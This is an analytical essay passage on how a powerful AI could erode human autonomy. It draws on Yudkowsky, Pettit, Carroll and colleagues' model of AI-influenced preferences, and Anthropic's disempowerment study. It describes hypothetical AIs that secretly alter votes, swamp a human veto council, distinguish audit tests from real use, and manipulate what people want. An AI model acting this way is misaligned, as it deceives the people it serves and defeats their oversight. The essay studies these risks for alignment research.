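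An AI can also let people choose whatever they like and then adjust the result. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines an AI that wants someone to make at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that she will make $999,750 on her own, so it gives her $250. On one view, she earned 99.975 per cent of the money, but on another, her work made no difference, because the AI would have given her the whole million if it had foreseen that she would do nothing.

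He compares this with an AI that gives her a flat $1,000,000 and leaves her to earn whatever she can on top. The table extends his example to other levels of earnings.

| She earns | Total with a top-up to $1,000,000 | Total with a flat gift of $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

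While her earnings are below the target, earning another dollar leaves her total unchanged with the top-up but raises it by a dollar with the gift. An AI that measured its interference by how much money it gave would record $250 for the top-up and $1,000,000 for the gift. But the speaker Yudkowsky seems to favour in his dialogue concludes that the gift interferes less.

The example is easy to dispute because it depends on forecasting. Once the AI has handed over the $250 and left, she would end up with only $250 if she stopped working, so her work does matter in the ordinary physical sense. It makes no difference only if one also considers what the AI would have done after a different forecast. This dispute would not arise if the AI waited until the end of the year and then topped up her account. One commenter on the essay proposed a test that works in both cases, which is to ask how the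 final result would have changed if she had worked harder or less hard, and whether the change is in proportion to what she did.

Correcting the results of people's choices isn't always a loss. Yudkowsky accepts that someone trying to cure cancer wouldn't care whether she or an AI cured it. A guaranteed minimum income cancels the effects of some bad decisions, and many people would welcome one set well below what they hoped to earn. People lose more as the AI corrects a wider range of results. If it brought every business, friendship and exam up to a standard it considered satisfactory, people would still make choices, but the results would hardly vary.

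### Options that are hard to reach

An option can be open and still take so much effort that few people use it. Suppose any resident of the nurse's town may stop the AI from managing her household, but the procedure has seven steps, and 30 per cent of the people still trying give up at each one. Only about 8 per cent of those who start will finish. The AI has blocked nobody, and it might treat the low number of people who opt out as evidence that residents are content.

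Some obstacles protect people, such as a week's wait before an irreversible operation. A delay meant to help people think should come before whichever choice is harder to undo. If joining takes one click and leaving takes seven steps, even though people who leave could easily rejoin, the extra steps probably serve someone other than the person leaving.

### Skills that fade

Yudkowsky also worries about help that people believe to be so reliable that they no longer feel any pressure to use their own strength. He compares it to a trust fund of a hundred million dollars, which leaves a child plenty to do but little need to do it. (He adds that not every child with such a fund turns out badly.)

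Suppose the nurse's town keeps the legal right to run its own water supply, but the AI has run it without a fault for sixty years and no resident knows how to. The AI would obey if the town voted to take it back, but nobody could responsibly vote for that. This could happen without the AI intending it, and each thing it did for the town may have really helped.

An AI could try to keep people capable by pretending it would not rescue them. Yudkowsky rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. He is also wary of changing people so that they stay energetic however much help they expect, and would rather change their surroundings first.

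People give up skills all the time, and few now regret losing some of them, such as shoeing a horse. The skills worth keeping are those that people need to judge the AI's work or to manage without it. If they lost these skills, people would struggle to notice that the AI had altered a result, and would depend on it too much to stop using it if they did notice.

### A ballot that controls less than it offers

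For example, each resident of the town votes to spend her own share of the budget on a park, a swimming pool, an independent newspaper or a fund for replacing the AI. The AI secretly changes every vote for the newspaper or the fund into a vote for the park. In a typical year, 49 per cent of residents choose the park, 49 per cent the pool, 1 per cent the newspaper and 1 per cent the fund. The table shows how this ballot and an honest one would score on several measures.

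| Measure | Honest ballot | Altered ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Options on the ballot | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Votes without interference | 100% | 98% |
| Effective empowerment | 1.14 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Goal-attainment power | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Counting options does not detect the change at all, because the ballot still lists four. The rate of interference barely changes, because 98 per cent of residents choose something the AI permits. Effective empowerment, which measures the influence people have when they choose as they normally do, falls by only 0.14 bits. People voted for the newspaper or the fund so rarely that those votes carried little information.

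Empowerment falls by half because it covers every pattern of choice a voter might adopt, and her vote can now produce only two results. Goal-attainment power also falls by half. Leaving aside delay and mistakes, a voter is certain to get whichever of the four projects she wants with the honest ballot, but she has no chance of getting two of them with the altered one.

The loopholes described earlier remain. If the AI counts the written record of the vote as a result, empowerment stays at 2 bits. The AI could also restore the lost bit by offering the park with red or green benches and the pool with blue or white tiles, although the newspaper and the fund would still be impossible.

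An alteration that affects only 2 per cent of votes also harms the other 98 per cent of voters, because they can no longer change their votes and have them count. If the AI began to govern badly and most residents came to want a newspaper or a new system, their votes would fail when they needed them.

Watching ordinary votes is a slow way to discover the alteration. An auditor who traced 50 random votes from ballot to budget would have a 36 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. If she instead cast one test vote for each option, she would find the problem after four votes. This assumes that the AI cannot tell her test votes from real ones, which is a strong assumption about an AI that predicts people as well as Black predicts Jones.

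### Cookie consent in Europe

Websites in the European Union have to let visitors refuse non-essential cookies, though many sites would prefer that visitors accept them. Cookies are small files that a site stores on a visitor's device, often to track what the visitor looks at. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the EU's ePrivacy Directive currently requires a site to get consent before it stores or reads cookies, unless it strictly needs them to transmit a communication or provide a service the visitor asked for. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be free, informed and unambiguous, and it must be as easy to withdraw as to give.

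Small changes to a consent banner can have large effects on whether people consent. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined the banners on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8 per cent met minimal requirements based on European law. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first page increased consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed controls there reduced it by 8 to 20 points. The experiment was small, but people could still refuse on a later page, so this is fairly direct evidence that a little extra effort can change what people appear to choose.

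GDPR Local's *Cookie Banner Reform Where the EU Digital Omnibus Debate Stands* cites research published by the campaign group noyb suggesting that only 3 to 10 per cent of users actively want sites to track them, while banner design pushes consent rates as high as 90 per cent. If 10 per cent of a site's users wanted tracking and 90 per cent consented, at most one consent in nine would come from somebody who wanted it. The usual gap is probably smaller, since 90 per cent is a maximum and noyb campaigns against tracking. Some people may also not want tracking but accept it as a fair exchange for a free site.

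Sometimes a refusal has no effect. In October 2026 the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined two companies in the Fnac Darty retail group a total of €7 million. Rijo (2026), in *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent*, reports that inspectors opened the Fnac shopping app, tapped "Continue without accepting" and found that the app still sent a user identifier and the products viewed to an outside domain. About 37,400 people used the app each day.

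The banner told users that trackers for recommendations would run even if they refused, and the companies argued that these trackers needed no consent. According to CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application*, the regulator held that the trackers required consent because personalised recommendations were not strictly necessary for a service users had expressly requested. The companies have a month to show that their new tool obtains consent where necessary, after which they face a penalty of €10,000 for each day of delay.

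The inspectors proved the breach much as the auditor does by casting a test vote for the newspaper. They chose the option the companies had the least interest in respecting and checked what happened. This took one online inspection, in March 2024, but the fine came more than three years after noyb's complaint.

The CNIL also has a faster procedure for simple cases. Cookie Gate's *CNIL's Fast-Track Fines* counts 38 such penalties between June and October 2026, totalling €302,800 and averaging about €8,000. The main issues included cookies, data security and marketing. These fines cannot exceed €20,000, and the regulator does not name the organisations, so they presumably do little to deter large companies.

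In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a simpler system, in which people could set their choice once in their browser and websites would have to respect it. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that this would have spared people repeated requests for at least six months. Member states dropped the browser signal from the Council of the EU's draft in June 2026. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that this followed intense lobbying in which Google played a central role. Germany and France had warned that the signal could harm the European economy. In September, 19 digital rights groups urged lawmakers to keep the signal, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*.

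The EU Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the position would keep consent banners but list six purposes for which sites need no consent, and that sites would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. This is not yet law, and the European Parliament has yet to adopt its own position, which Rudl expects it to do in February 2027.

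Even with a four-month wait, repeated requests can wear people down. Suppose someone doesn't want to be tracked but taps "accept" one time in ten, through haste or weariness. A site that asks her nine times in three years has a 61 per cent chance of getting her consent at least once. A lasting browser signal would largely remove this problem if sites obeyed it, though after the Fnac case it seems clear that regulators would have to check whether they did.

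### Pleasing the doorkeeper

The residents who vote on the town budget might eventually work out which votes the AI alters and stop casting them. Interference would then fall from 2 per cent to zero, but the residents would have no more control over the budget than before. If freedom is only the absence of interference, giving in has made them freer.

Isaiah Berlin called freedom in this sense negative liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes it as how many doors are open to a person. *The instability of freedom as noninterference* (Pettit, 2011) contrasts Berlin with Thomas Hobbes, who held that a person is free if the door she prefers is open. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by losing the wish to leave, and concluded that every door must be open, including those the person does not want to use.

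Berlin argued that a prisoner can't become free by changing his wishes. Pettit uses the same reasoning against Berlin's view that freedom requires only open doors. Suppose a doorkeeper can lock a door and will do so unless he likes the person who wants to go through. On Berlin's view, she could become free by flattering him. Pettit finds this just as hard to believe, because she, like the prisoner, has only adapted to someone else's power. He concludes that freedom also requires that nobody have the power to lock the door, and he calls this nondomination.

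The think tank IEET's *Freedom*, a summary of the argument by John Danaher, uses Mary Wollstonecraft's example of a wife so charming that her husband lets her do as she likes. He never interferes, but she still acts only with his permission. An AI that measured freedom by how rarely it interfered would count everyone as fully free if they had all learned to charm it, even though they still needed its permission to act.

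The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have developed a good reply for defenders of noninterference. They measure freedom by the combinations of actions open to a person. With the doorkeeper in place, a woman can flatter him and go out, flatter him and stay in, or stay in without flattering him, but she cannot go out without flattering him. Flattering him gets her through the door but doesn't make her any freer, because that fourth combination is still closed to her. The argument about flattery therefore fails against this version of noninterference.

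They also consider how likely interference is. A doorkeeper who has a 30 per cent chance of locking the door reduces a person's freedom more than one who has a 1 per cent chance. On this view, an unused power matters only to the extent that its holder might use it, so a doorkeeper who would certainly never lock the door does not reduce the person's freedom.

Pettit would reject that conclusion, because a slave with a reliably kind master still depends on the master's will. A defender of noninterference can answer that the slave's inferior standing is a great wrong but a different one from lack of freedom. The philosopher Thomas Simpson has raised another difficulty for nondomination. A large enough group of citizens could always overpower any individual by acting together, so perhaps nobody has ever been free in this demanding sense.

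For a superintelligence with slightly wrong values, this disagreement matters less than it might seem, because both sides have reason to worry about the AI's power if nobody can justify a low estimate of the probability that it will interfere. Its good record may not justify one, since the AI may have behaved well only in conditions where it wanted what people wanted.

A measure based only on each person's chance of interference can also miss how a risk is distributed. Imagine a million landlords, each with one tenant and an independent 1 per cent chance of locking that tenant out. About 10,000 tenants lose their homes, and the other 990,000 can help them. Now imagine one AI that controls every lock and has a 1 per cent chance of closing them all. Each tenant faces the same risk as before, but if the AI closes the locks, nobody is left outside its control to help. The measure gives both cases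 the same score, even though the concern about powerful doorkeepers applies much more strongly to the AI.

### Nondomination and superintelligence

A superintelligence is necessarily more capable than people, so nondomination would be impossible if it required the AI to lack the ability to interfere. A weaker standard requires only that people can check the AI's power. By that standard, an AI would not dominate people who could reliably overrule and replace it.

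An AI could meet this standard on paper too. It might give a council of ten people a veto over everything it does, then send them 10,000 decisions a day. If the members split the decisions evenly and each worked eight hours, they would have about 29 seconds per decision. They would veto few decisions, which would look like approval. As with the ballot, the only convincing test would be to veto something the AI wanted and see whether it stopped.

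An AI that treated nondomination as a score to maximise could raise the score by taking away the power that employers, governments and parents have over other people. To do so, it would need more power than any of them. If its designers had forgotten to count the AI as a possible dominator, it would report complete success once it was the only one left with power over people.

People might also keep certain things out of the AI's reach, for example by counting paper ballots by hand. This could work well against an AI confined to particular tasks, but it would probably fail against a superintelligence that could talk to the people counting.

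Another approach is to limit the AI's discretion instead of its ability. A mountain can kill a climber, but she gains nothing by flattering it, because it cannot be pleased. People would likewise gain nothing by flattering an AI that did not treat them according to what it thought of them, even if it remained very powerful.

### Stable rules instead of case-by-case help

Yudkowsky proposes something like this, starting from the legal practice of following precedent. He says its main purpose is to make the law predictable, so that people can sign contracts and plan their lives. He also notes that people pray to gods but not to gravity. They learn how gravity works and design aeroplanes accordingly.

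He therefore suggests that a superintelligence might help people by giving them a world with better rules, stable and clear enough for them to use for their own purposes, and otherwise leave them alone. He is not sure this is the best kind of help, but thinks any alternative should be at least as good.

The flat gift of $1,000,000 can follow such a rule, while the $250 top-up depends on a forecast about one person. A ballot that openly offered only the park and the pool would give people no more control than the altered ballot, but it would be better in that they would know about the restriction and could campaign against it. People would also have little reason to try to please the AI, since the rules would be the same whatever it thought of them.

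One commenter objected that the laws of physics are simple but the rules people want concern complicated matters, and that an alien intelligence might have to keep making judgments to apply them. Yudkowsky replied that judges also reason in complicated ways, but people can predict them because they reason similarly. This helps only if the AI would interpret the rules as people do. He conceded that modern law already fails his test because nobody can know all of it, and suggested that one person should be able to read the whole law in a month.

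Limiting the length of the rules would also limit how precisely an AI could steer people by choosing them. Someone who read for 16 hours a day at 250 words a minute could read about 7.2 million words in a month, which is roughly 350 million bits of ordinary text. Recording one yes-or-no decision from each of eight billion people takes 8 billion bits. There are far more possible combinations of decisions than possible law books of that length, so the AI could not find a law book to produce every combination it might want, however well it predicted people. If it instead helped people case by case, it could adjust each life separately.

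A few well-chosen rules could still push nearly everyone in the same direction. Yudkowsky also acknowledges that a flat gift is less innocent if the AI chose it so that the person would end up with exactly $1,999,750. People would therefore need to have some say over the rules as well as understand them.

Stable rules also make help less flexible. An AI that followed them strictly would not catch a child falling from a window unless the rules already covered such falls. If it made an exception for one child, other parents would reasonably ask for exceptions too, and people would again benefit from learning what persuades the AI.

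## Can an AI respect every choice while shaping what people want?

An AI could count every vote honestly, follow rules that everyone can read, and still get the results it favours by changing what voters want. In the opening scene, the nurse is free to retrain but no longer wants to, so she has nothing to complain about.

### Becoming free by wanting less

Berlin's argument about the prisoner applies to the nurse too. He wrote that if freedom is only doing as one wishes, "I need only contract or extinguish my wishes and I am made free."

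*The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (Pettit, 2009) restates the disagreement between Berlin and Hobbes in terms of probability. Suppose the AI would block any application the nurse made to the ambulance service, but none for a nursing post. If she is equally likely to apply for either, she has a 50 per cent chance of being blocked. If the AI puts her off ambulances until she would apply to the service only one time in a hundred, the chance falls to 1 per cent, and Hobbes would have to say that she is more likely to be free. Berlin would see no improvement, because the AI would still block her every time she applied to the ambulance service.

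Berlin's view helps less if the AI puts her off joining the ambulance service but leaves her free to join. Pettit's list of ways to interfere with a choice includes manipulating someone into avoiding an option, so one could say that the AI has removed the option. But that argument requires a way to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

Defining freedom without reference to wants also causes trouble, because a ban on seeing one's children would then restrict freedom no more than a ban on humming one particular tune. One possible fix is to leave wants out but consider the intentions of whoever imposes a restriction. That would cover an AI that set out to keep the nurse in her job, but it might miss one that changed her tastes as a side effect of pursuing high satisfaction scores, without anything like an intention to restrict her.

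The philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that adjust to what people can get. In the fable behind the title of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983), a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that people don't intend these changes. A nurse who knows she can't retrain and sets out to enjoy the job she has is changing her wants on purpose, which is different and perhaps wise.

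An AI that controlled both the supply of jobs and the news about them could put some jobs out of reach in order to change what people want, whereas nobody in the fable put the grapes out of reach to change the fox's tastes. People might also adapt without any such plan. The theory in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that some heavy users of AI will come to experience their dependence as a preference, which it calls preference inversion. They would then not want to recover the abilities they had lost.

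### A model in which wants can change

In most models of AI alignment, a person has one fixed set of values. Carroll and colleagues built a model in which her values can change and the AI can change them. At each step, the world is in some state and the person is in some "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges the AI's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, a rule that scores the AI's actions, so the same action may score differently in different cognitive states. The AI's actions can alter both the world and her cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no plan is best according to the reward functions of all the cognitive states the AI could bring about.

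The paper's main example concerns a man called Bob. At each step the AI can either show him conspiracy theories, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural outlook. Natural Bob scores being left alone at +10 and being influenced at −100, while conspiracy-theorist Bob scores them at −100 and +100 respectively.

Suppose the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time. The first act of influence subtracts 100 points, because natural Bob is judging it, but every later one adds 100.

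| Steps | Always leave Bob alone | Always influence Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The AI gains by influencing Bob from the third step onwards. Natural Bob would have scored all ten steps of influence at −1,000, but the AI consults him only once.

Natural Bob could make influence the worse option by giving the loss of his outlook a much lower score, but he would have to score the first act below −800 over ten steps and below −89,900 over a thousand. Carroll and colleagues object that if natural Bob may adjust his scores to protect himself, the conspiracy theorist may do the same, and the two would keep making their scores more extreme forever.

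Adding up scores in this way can even overrule a person whose different versions all agree. In another of the paper's examples, someone in her ordinary state scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence puts her in a state where she scores both options 20 points higher, at 25 and 20. Both versions of her prefer being left alone. But over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50 points, while influencing her nine times and then stopping earns 185. Someone who cared only about how good people feel might accept this result, but it is hard to reconcile with letting her govern her own life.

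The scores alone can't show whether an AI's influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise. Diana dislikes nudges when she is tired but wants them when she is energised, and the scores are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only the scores has to treat them alike. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people whose moral judgments shift over time. An AI should ideally follow the changes that come from fuller deliberation, and it can identify them only if it understands what caused them.

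### When changing someone pays

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about when an AI does best by changing a person's values. It covers any finite world without chance in which a person has two possible sets of values and a single action can switch her permanently from the first to the second. Suppose the AI can get a higher average score per step after the switch, judged by her new values, than it can get without ever switching her, judged by her original values. Then every optimal plan switches her, provided the AI plans far enough ahead.

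The proof depends on the difference between a single cost and a continuing gain. Making the switch costs a fixed amount, while the advantage grows with every step, so the gain eventually exceeds the cost. If changing someone's wants cost 1,000 points and each later day then scored 1 point higher, the change would pay for itself in under three years. (Bob falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the AI leaves him alone, but the arithmetic is much the same.)

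The theorem requires the new self to be easier to please than the old one. This requirement is easy for a superintelligence to meet, since it could presumably produce many different versions of the nurse and would need only one whose wants were easier to satisfy.

An AI that planned only two steps ahead would leave Bob alone, so a shorter planning horizon seems like a solution. It does help, because an AI that plans only ten steps ahead can't learn a scheme that takes fifty, and it has less time to make up what it loses by carrying out any scheme it does find.

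But a system with a short horizon also ignores the harm its influence does later. Carroll and colleagues describe a news service that can offer real news or misleading headlines. The headlines get clicks at once but disillusion readers later, so a system that plans one step ahead always chooses them, while one that plans further ahead mostly avoids them. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a system with a longer horizon might learn that addicted viewers watch more, in which case the designer would have replaced one kind of influence with another.

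It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose a video service always picks the next video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session, then retrains its predictions on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this process leads to the same behaviour as planning the whole session, even though each choice looks like a single step.

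### Eight answers to whose wants count

If the horizon can't solve the problem, the designer has to decide which version of the person should judge the AI. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Objective | Who judges | What the AI does to Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influences him | Rewards influence |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influences him | Rewards influence even more |
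| Initial reward | The person at the start | Keeps him as he began | Locks in old wants |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | Rules out improvement, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI does not alter how her values develop | Leaves him alone | Often ends in inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Keeps him as it finds him | Can reward quick influence |
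| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Depends on the version | Needs a moral choice, and can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | Every version the AI could bring about | Leaves him alone | Often ends in inaction |

Final reward has some appeal because people often judge things better in hindsight, but it places no limit on how the AI influences Bob. The AI has an incentive to influence him even if there is only one step, because Bob judges that step after the AI has influenced him. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual training of language models on human ratings resembles this objective, since raters judge an answer after reading it. They also think that recommender systems that maximise engagement over time resemble real-time reward. Both comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions, and they concern what training rewards, not what deployed systems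 have done to anyone.

An AI that uses initial reward may still change what a person wants, even though that reward ignores all later wants. If Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one, and if he recovers by chance, it turns him back. Sometimes the AI pushes a person away from the values it serves. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him writing, although he now scores every step at −10. An AI that uses natural shifts reward does the same, because without its help he would have kept the ambition.

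ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. The AI may act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as if the AI had done nothing. Among the plans that pass, it picks one that it cannot improve for one version without making it worse for another. This sometimes allows the AI to influence people. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, whose possible selves all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. But the rule that makes the AI leave Bob alone also makes it leave Diana on the sofa.

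ParetoUD would probably restrict a more capable AI even more. The rule gives a veto to every version of the person that the AI could produce, and a more persuasive AI could produce more of them. If it could turn the nurse into someone who hated all change, that imaginary nurse could veto the real one's retraining.

The rule also assumes that doing nothing is a clear alternative. That makes sense for an app that someone might never have installed, but much less for an AI that already supplies a whole town with jobs and news, since stopping would itself change what people want. Carroll and colleagues admit that the baseline can be hard to define, and say designers should then be even more cautious about influence.

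### Changing the person who chooses

By changing what people want, an AI can perfectly follow two rules that sound like respect for autonomy: never override a choice, and make sure people get what they choose.

The first rule, which bans overriding people's choices, can give the AI more reason to influence people before they choose, unless another rule limits influence. Suppose that training the nurse as a paramedic would take the AI 100 units of effort, finding her another desk job would take 1, and talking her out of the ambulance service would take 10. If the AI were free to refuse her, it would, and she would know it. Since it may never refuse, it can save 89 units by talking her out of the ambulance service first and then finding her the desk job.

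Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, describes a patient who knows she ought to have a treatment but refuses it because she fears the pain. Wright argues that an AI built to satisfy preferences would help her overcome the fear so that she accepted the treatment without protest, and would value her choice only as a means to her overall good. An AI modelled on Kant's idea of autonomy would first respect her refusal and only then help with the fear.

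The two AIs might behave identically for weeks, since both would offer comfort and information. The difference shows if she listens to everything and still refuses. Wright's preferred AI would stop there, while the other would have reason to keep looking for a way to get her to agree.

### Three tests on one example

An AI that never affected anyone's wants would be useless as a teacher. Someone who learns to read music, for example, will probably come to want different music. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which is open about its goals and lets people reflect, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their capacity to reason. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) makes a related criticism of systems that keep people engaged by exploiting momentary desires. A person is more than her momentary desires, so views she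 acquires this way are less fully hers.

These definitions do not show how to recognise a particular case. Suppose the nurse wants to become a paramedic, but keeping her in her current job would be easier for the AI. It never lies to her, but on evenings when she is exhausted, it shows her true stories about paramedics who burned out and leaves out the many who did well. After a year she drops the idea and feels relieved.

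For the philosopher John Christman, whether her new want is her own depends on how it arose. Roughly, a want is a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention, and if nothing was impairing her ability to reflect. Her new want fails the last condition because the AI chose evenings when she was too tired to think clearly.

The test works less well when the AI starts earlier. Suppose it had taught her since childhood that sensible people let the AI guide their ambitions. As an adult, she might watch the whole process with a clear head and not resist. Christman could answer that this upbringing had impaired her reflection. But every child learns how to reflect from somebody else, so he would need a separate account of which upbringings impair reflection.

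Another test is whether she would endorse the process if she knew about it. She might be furious, but since she now dreads ambulances, she might just as well be grateful. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar proposal by the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgment. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that a nudge might pass this test because it had manipulated the person judging it.

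Telling her in advance works better. If the AI had to tell her that it was showing her a story because she was tired and likely to give in, the story would probably be much less persuasive. A colleague who took her through the good and bad figures for both careers could say beforehand why she was doing it and be just as persuasive.

Secrecy is an unreliable sign of manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds that defining manipulation as hidden influence is both too broad and too narrow. People don't keep track of all the ways their friends affect their tastes, and most of these influences are harmless. A friend who sulks until someone gives in is being manipulative without hiding anything.

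The last test is whether the person's earlier self would accept the change. The nurse who wanted to be a paramedic would not, so the AI fails the test. But the test would also rule out much of education, since many people are glad to have lost opinions that their younger selves would have defended. If Bob began as a conspiracy theorist, he would refuse to recover, so the test would lock in his initial views, just as initial reward does.

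We can ask whether the nurse's earlier self would have agreed to the method, rather than to the result. She might have agreed to hear balanced figures about both careers, whatever she ended up wanting, but probably not to a year of gloomy stories at bedtime. Pettigrew's own proposal requires people to approve of a nudge both before and after it, and ParetoUD extends that idea to every version of a person. Asking about the method at both times seems to handle the nurse's case better than any of the three tests alone. But it is too strict for an addict who would refuse all help beforehand, and it doesn't work for a small child who cannot yet understand the question.

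An AI could also get around a requirement that people approve changes to their desires both before and after, by asking for consent in small steps. Each month it could propose a change small enough that a nurse accepts it and is glad of it a month later. After a hundred months, she may want a life that would have horrified her at the start, even though she approved every step.

### Limits on how far wants may move

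Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits that would stop such a chain. They start from the model by Carroll and colleagues but want the AI to help people as much as it can within constraints on how it changes them. One constraint limits the gap between the wants a person is expected to have and those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a pupil, a human tutor. It caps both the size of the gap at every moment and the sum of the gaps over time.

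Suppose a scale from 0 to 1 measures how much the nurse wants to be a paramedic, and without the AI she would stay at 0.9. With a ceiling of 0.1 on the total change it can cause, the AI could not lower her score below 0.8, however slowly it acted.

Over a long enough period, any fixed budget rules out a lasting change in what she wants, whether good or bad. If the budget is 6 and the AI adds up the gap between her wants and the baseline once a month, a steady gap of 0.1 uses up the budget in five years. The AI would then have to bring her wants back to the baseline, even if all it had ever done was teach her to enjoy Bach.

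The formula also has a loophole because it compares only average wants. An AI could leave the average unchanged by tossing a coin to decide whether to make her love or loathe her job. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would close this loophole.

Kanwal and Tran also require that the person, at the end, should not regret how things went. On its own, this requirement has the same weakness as final reward, because the AI may have shaped the person who judges. Their condition on beliefs is more promising. The AI must not increase the factual errors that influence someone's wants. If a fifth of paramedics burn out and the bedtime stories lead the nurse to believe that most of them do, the AI has broken the rule. An auditor could show this by comparing her estimate with the real figure. But an AI can change wants without changing any belief, for instance by playing her favourite music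 whenever she sees pictures of her ward.

Kanwal and Tran do not claim that their constraints are the only correct ones, and they do not specify how large the limits should be. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for people whose wants already come from addiction or discrimination, so someone still has to decide which changes would be improvements.

### Everyone's wants come from somewhere

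A sceptic can reply that nobody's wants are free of influence. Parents, schools, friends and advertisers shaped the nurse long before any AI did, and she did not choose her native language or her first ideas of a good job. Kanwal and Tran agree that influence is natural and unavoidable, and that a system which structures people's interactions is never neutral. So autonomy can't require wants that are free of influence. But that doesn't make all influence equally acceptable, just as the fact that everyone depends on others doesn't make all dependence alike.

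One difference is whether somebody else controls the process. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) calls it a "manipulation externality" when one agent's action alters the process that forms another's preferences, and contrasts this with changes that come from a person's own learning or from public information. Unlike an ordinary externality, such as smoke from a factory, manipulation changes the preferences that would be used to measure its harm.

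Perrier's definition is meant only to establish when prices and transfers can sustain a given economic outcome. For that purpose, a change in preferences is harmless if it leaves the person wanting nothing else that she could afford. An AI that talked the nurse into being content would meet this condition. The definition therefore can't test for autonomy, although it explains why an economy full of manipulated people might look stable.

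*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) puts less weight on where wants came from than on what people can still do about them. People need to understand the consequences of their choices, be able to refuse or leave, be able to revise their ends, and have a say in governing the systems that structure their choices. This avoids having to trace every want back to childhood. If the nurse's interest in ambulances revived after a talk with an old friend, we could check whether the AI let it grow or quietly sent more bedtime stories. But this approach could miss an AI that leaves her fully able to revise her ends while making her so content that she never does.

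In comparing AI with parents and schools, the sceptic also overlooks that there are many of them and that they disagree, so a child of strict parents can meet adults who live differently. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to whole populations, whose values also change through cultural drift and between generations. An AI that advised everyone could shape the values of the nurse's friends, teachers and employers as well as her own, leaving her with no one to offer another view.

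The AI's influence would also become harder to detect. Measuring how much an AI has changed what someone wants requires an estimate of what she would have wanted without it. The best evidence would come from similar people whom the AI had never influenced, but if it advised everyone, there would be no such people left.

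## Do present AI systems show these distortions?

No company is known to have deployed an AI that maximises human autonomy, so the evidence about present systems is indirect. Developers judge AI assistants partly by whether people approve of them, keep using them or say they are satisfied. Researchers can check whether assistants that score well on these measures also leave people in control of their own lives.

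### What people approve of in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. It defines a conversation as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less her own, or her actions less faithful to her values. Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so the study mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects.

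A Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest from none to severe. A conversation counts as severe for beliefs if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion, and severe for actions if the person hands over many decisions in several parts of her life. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
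|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

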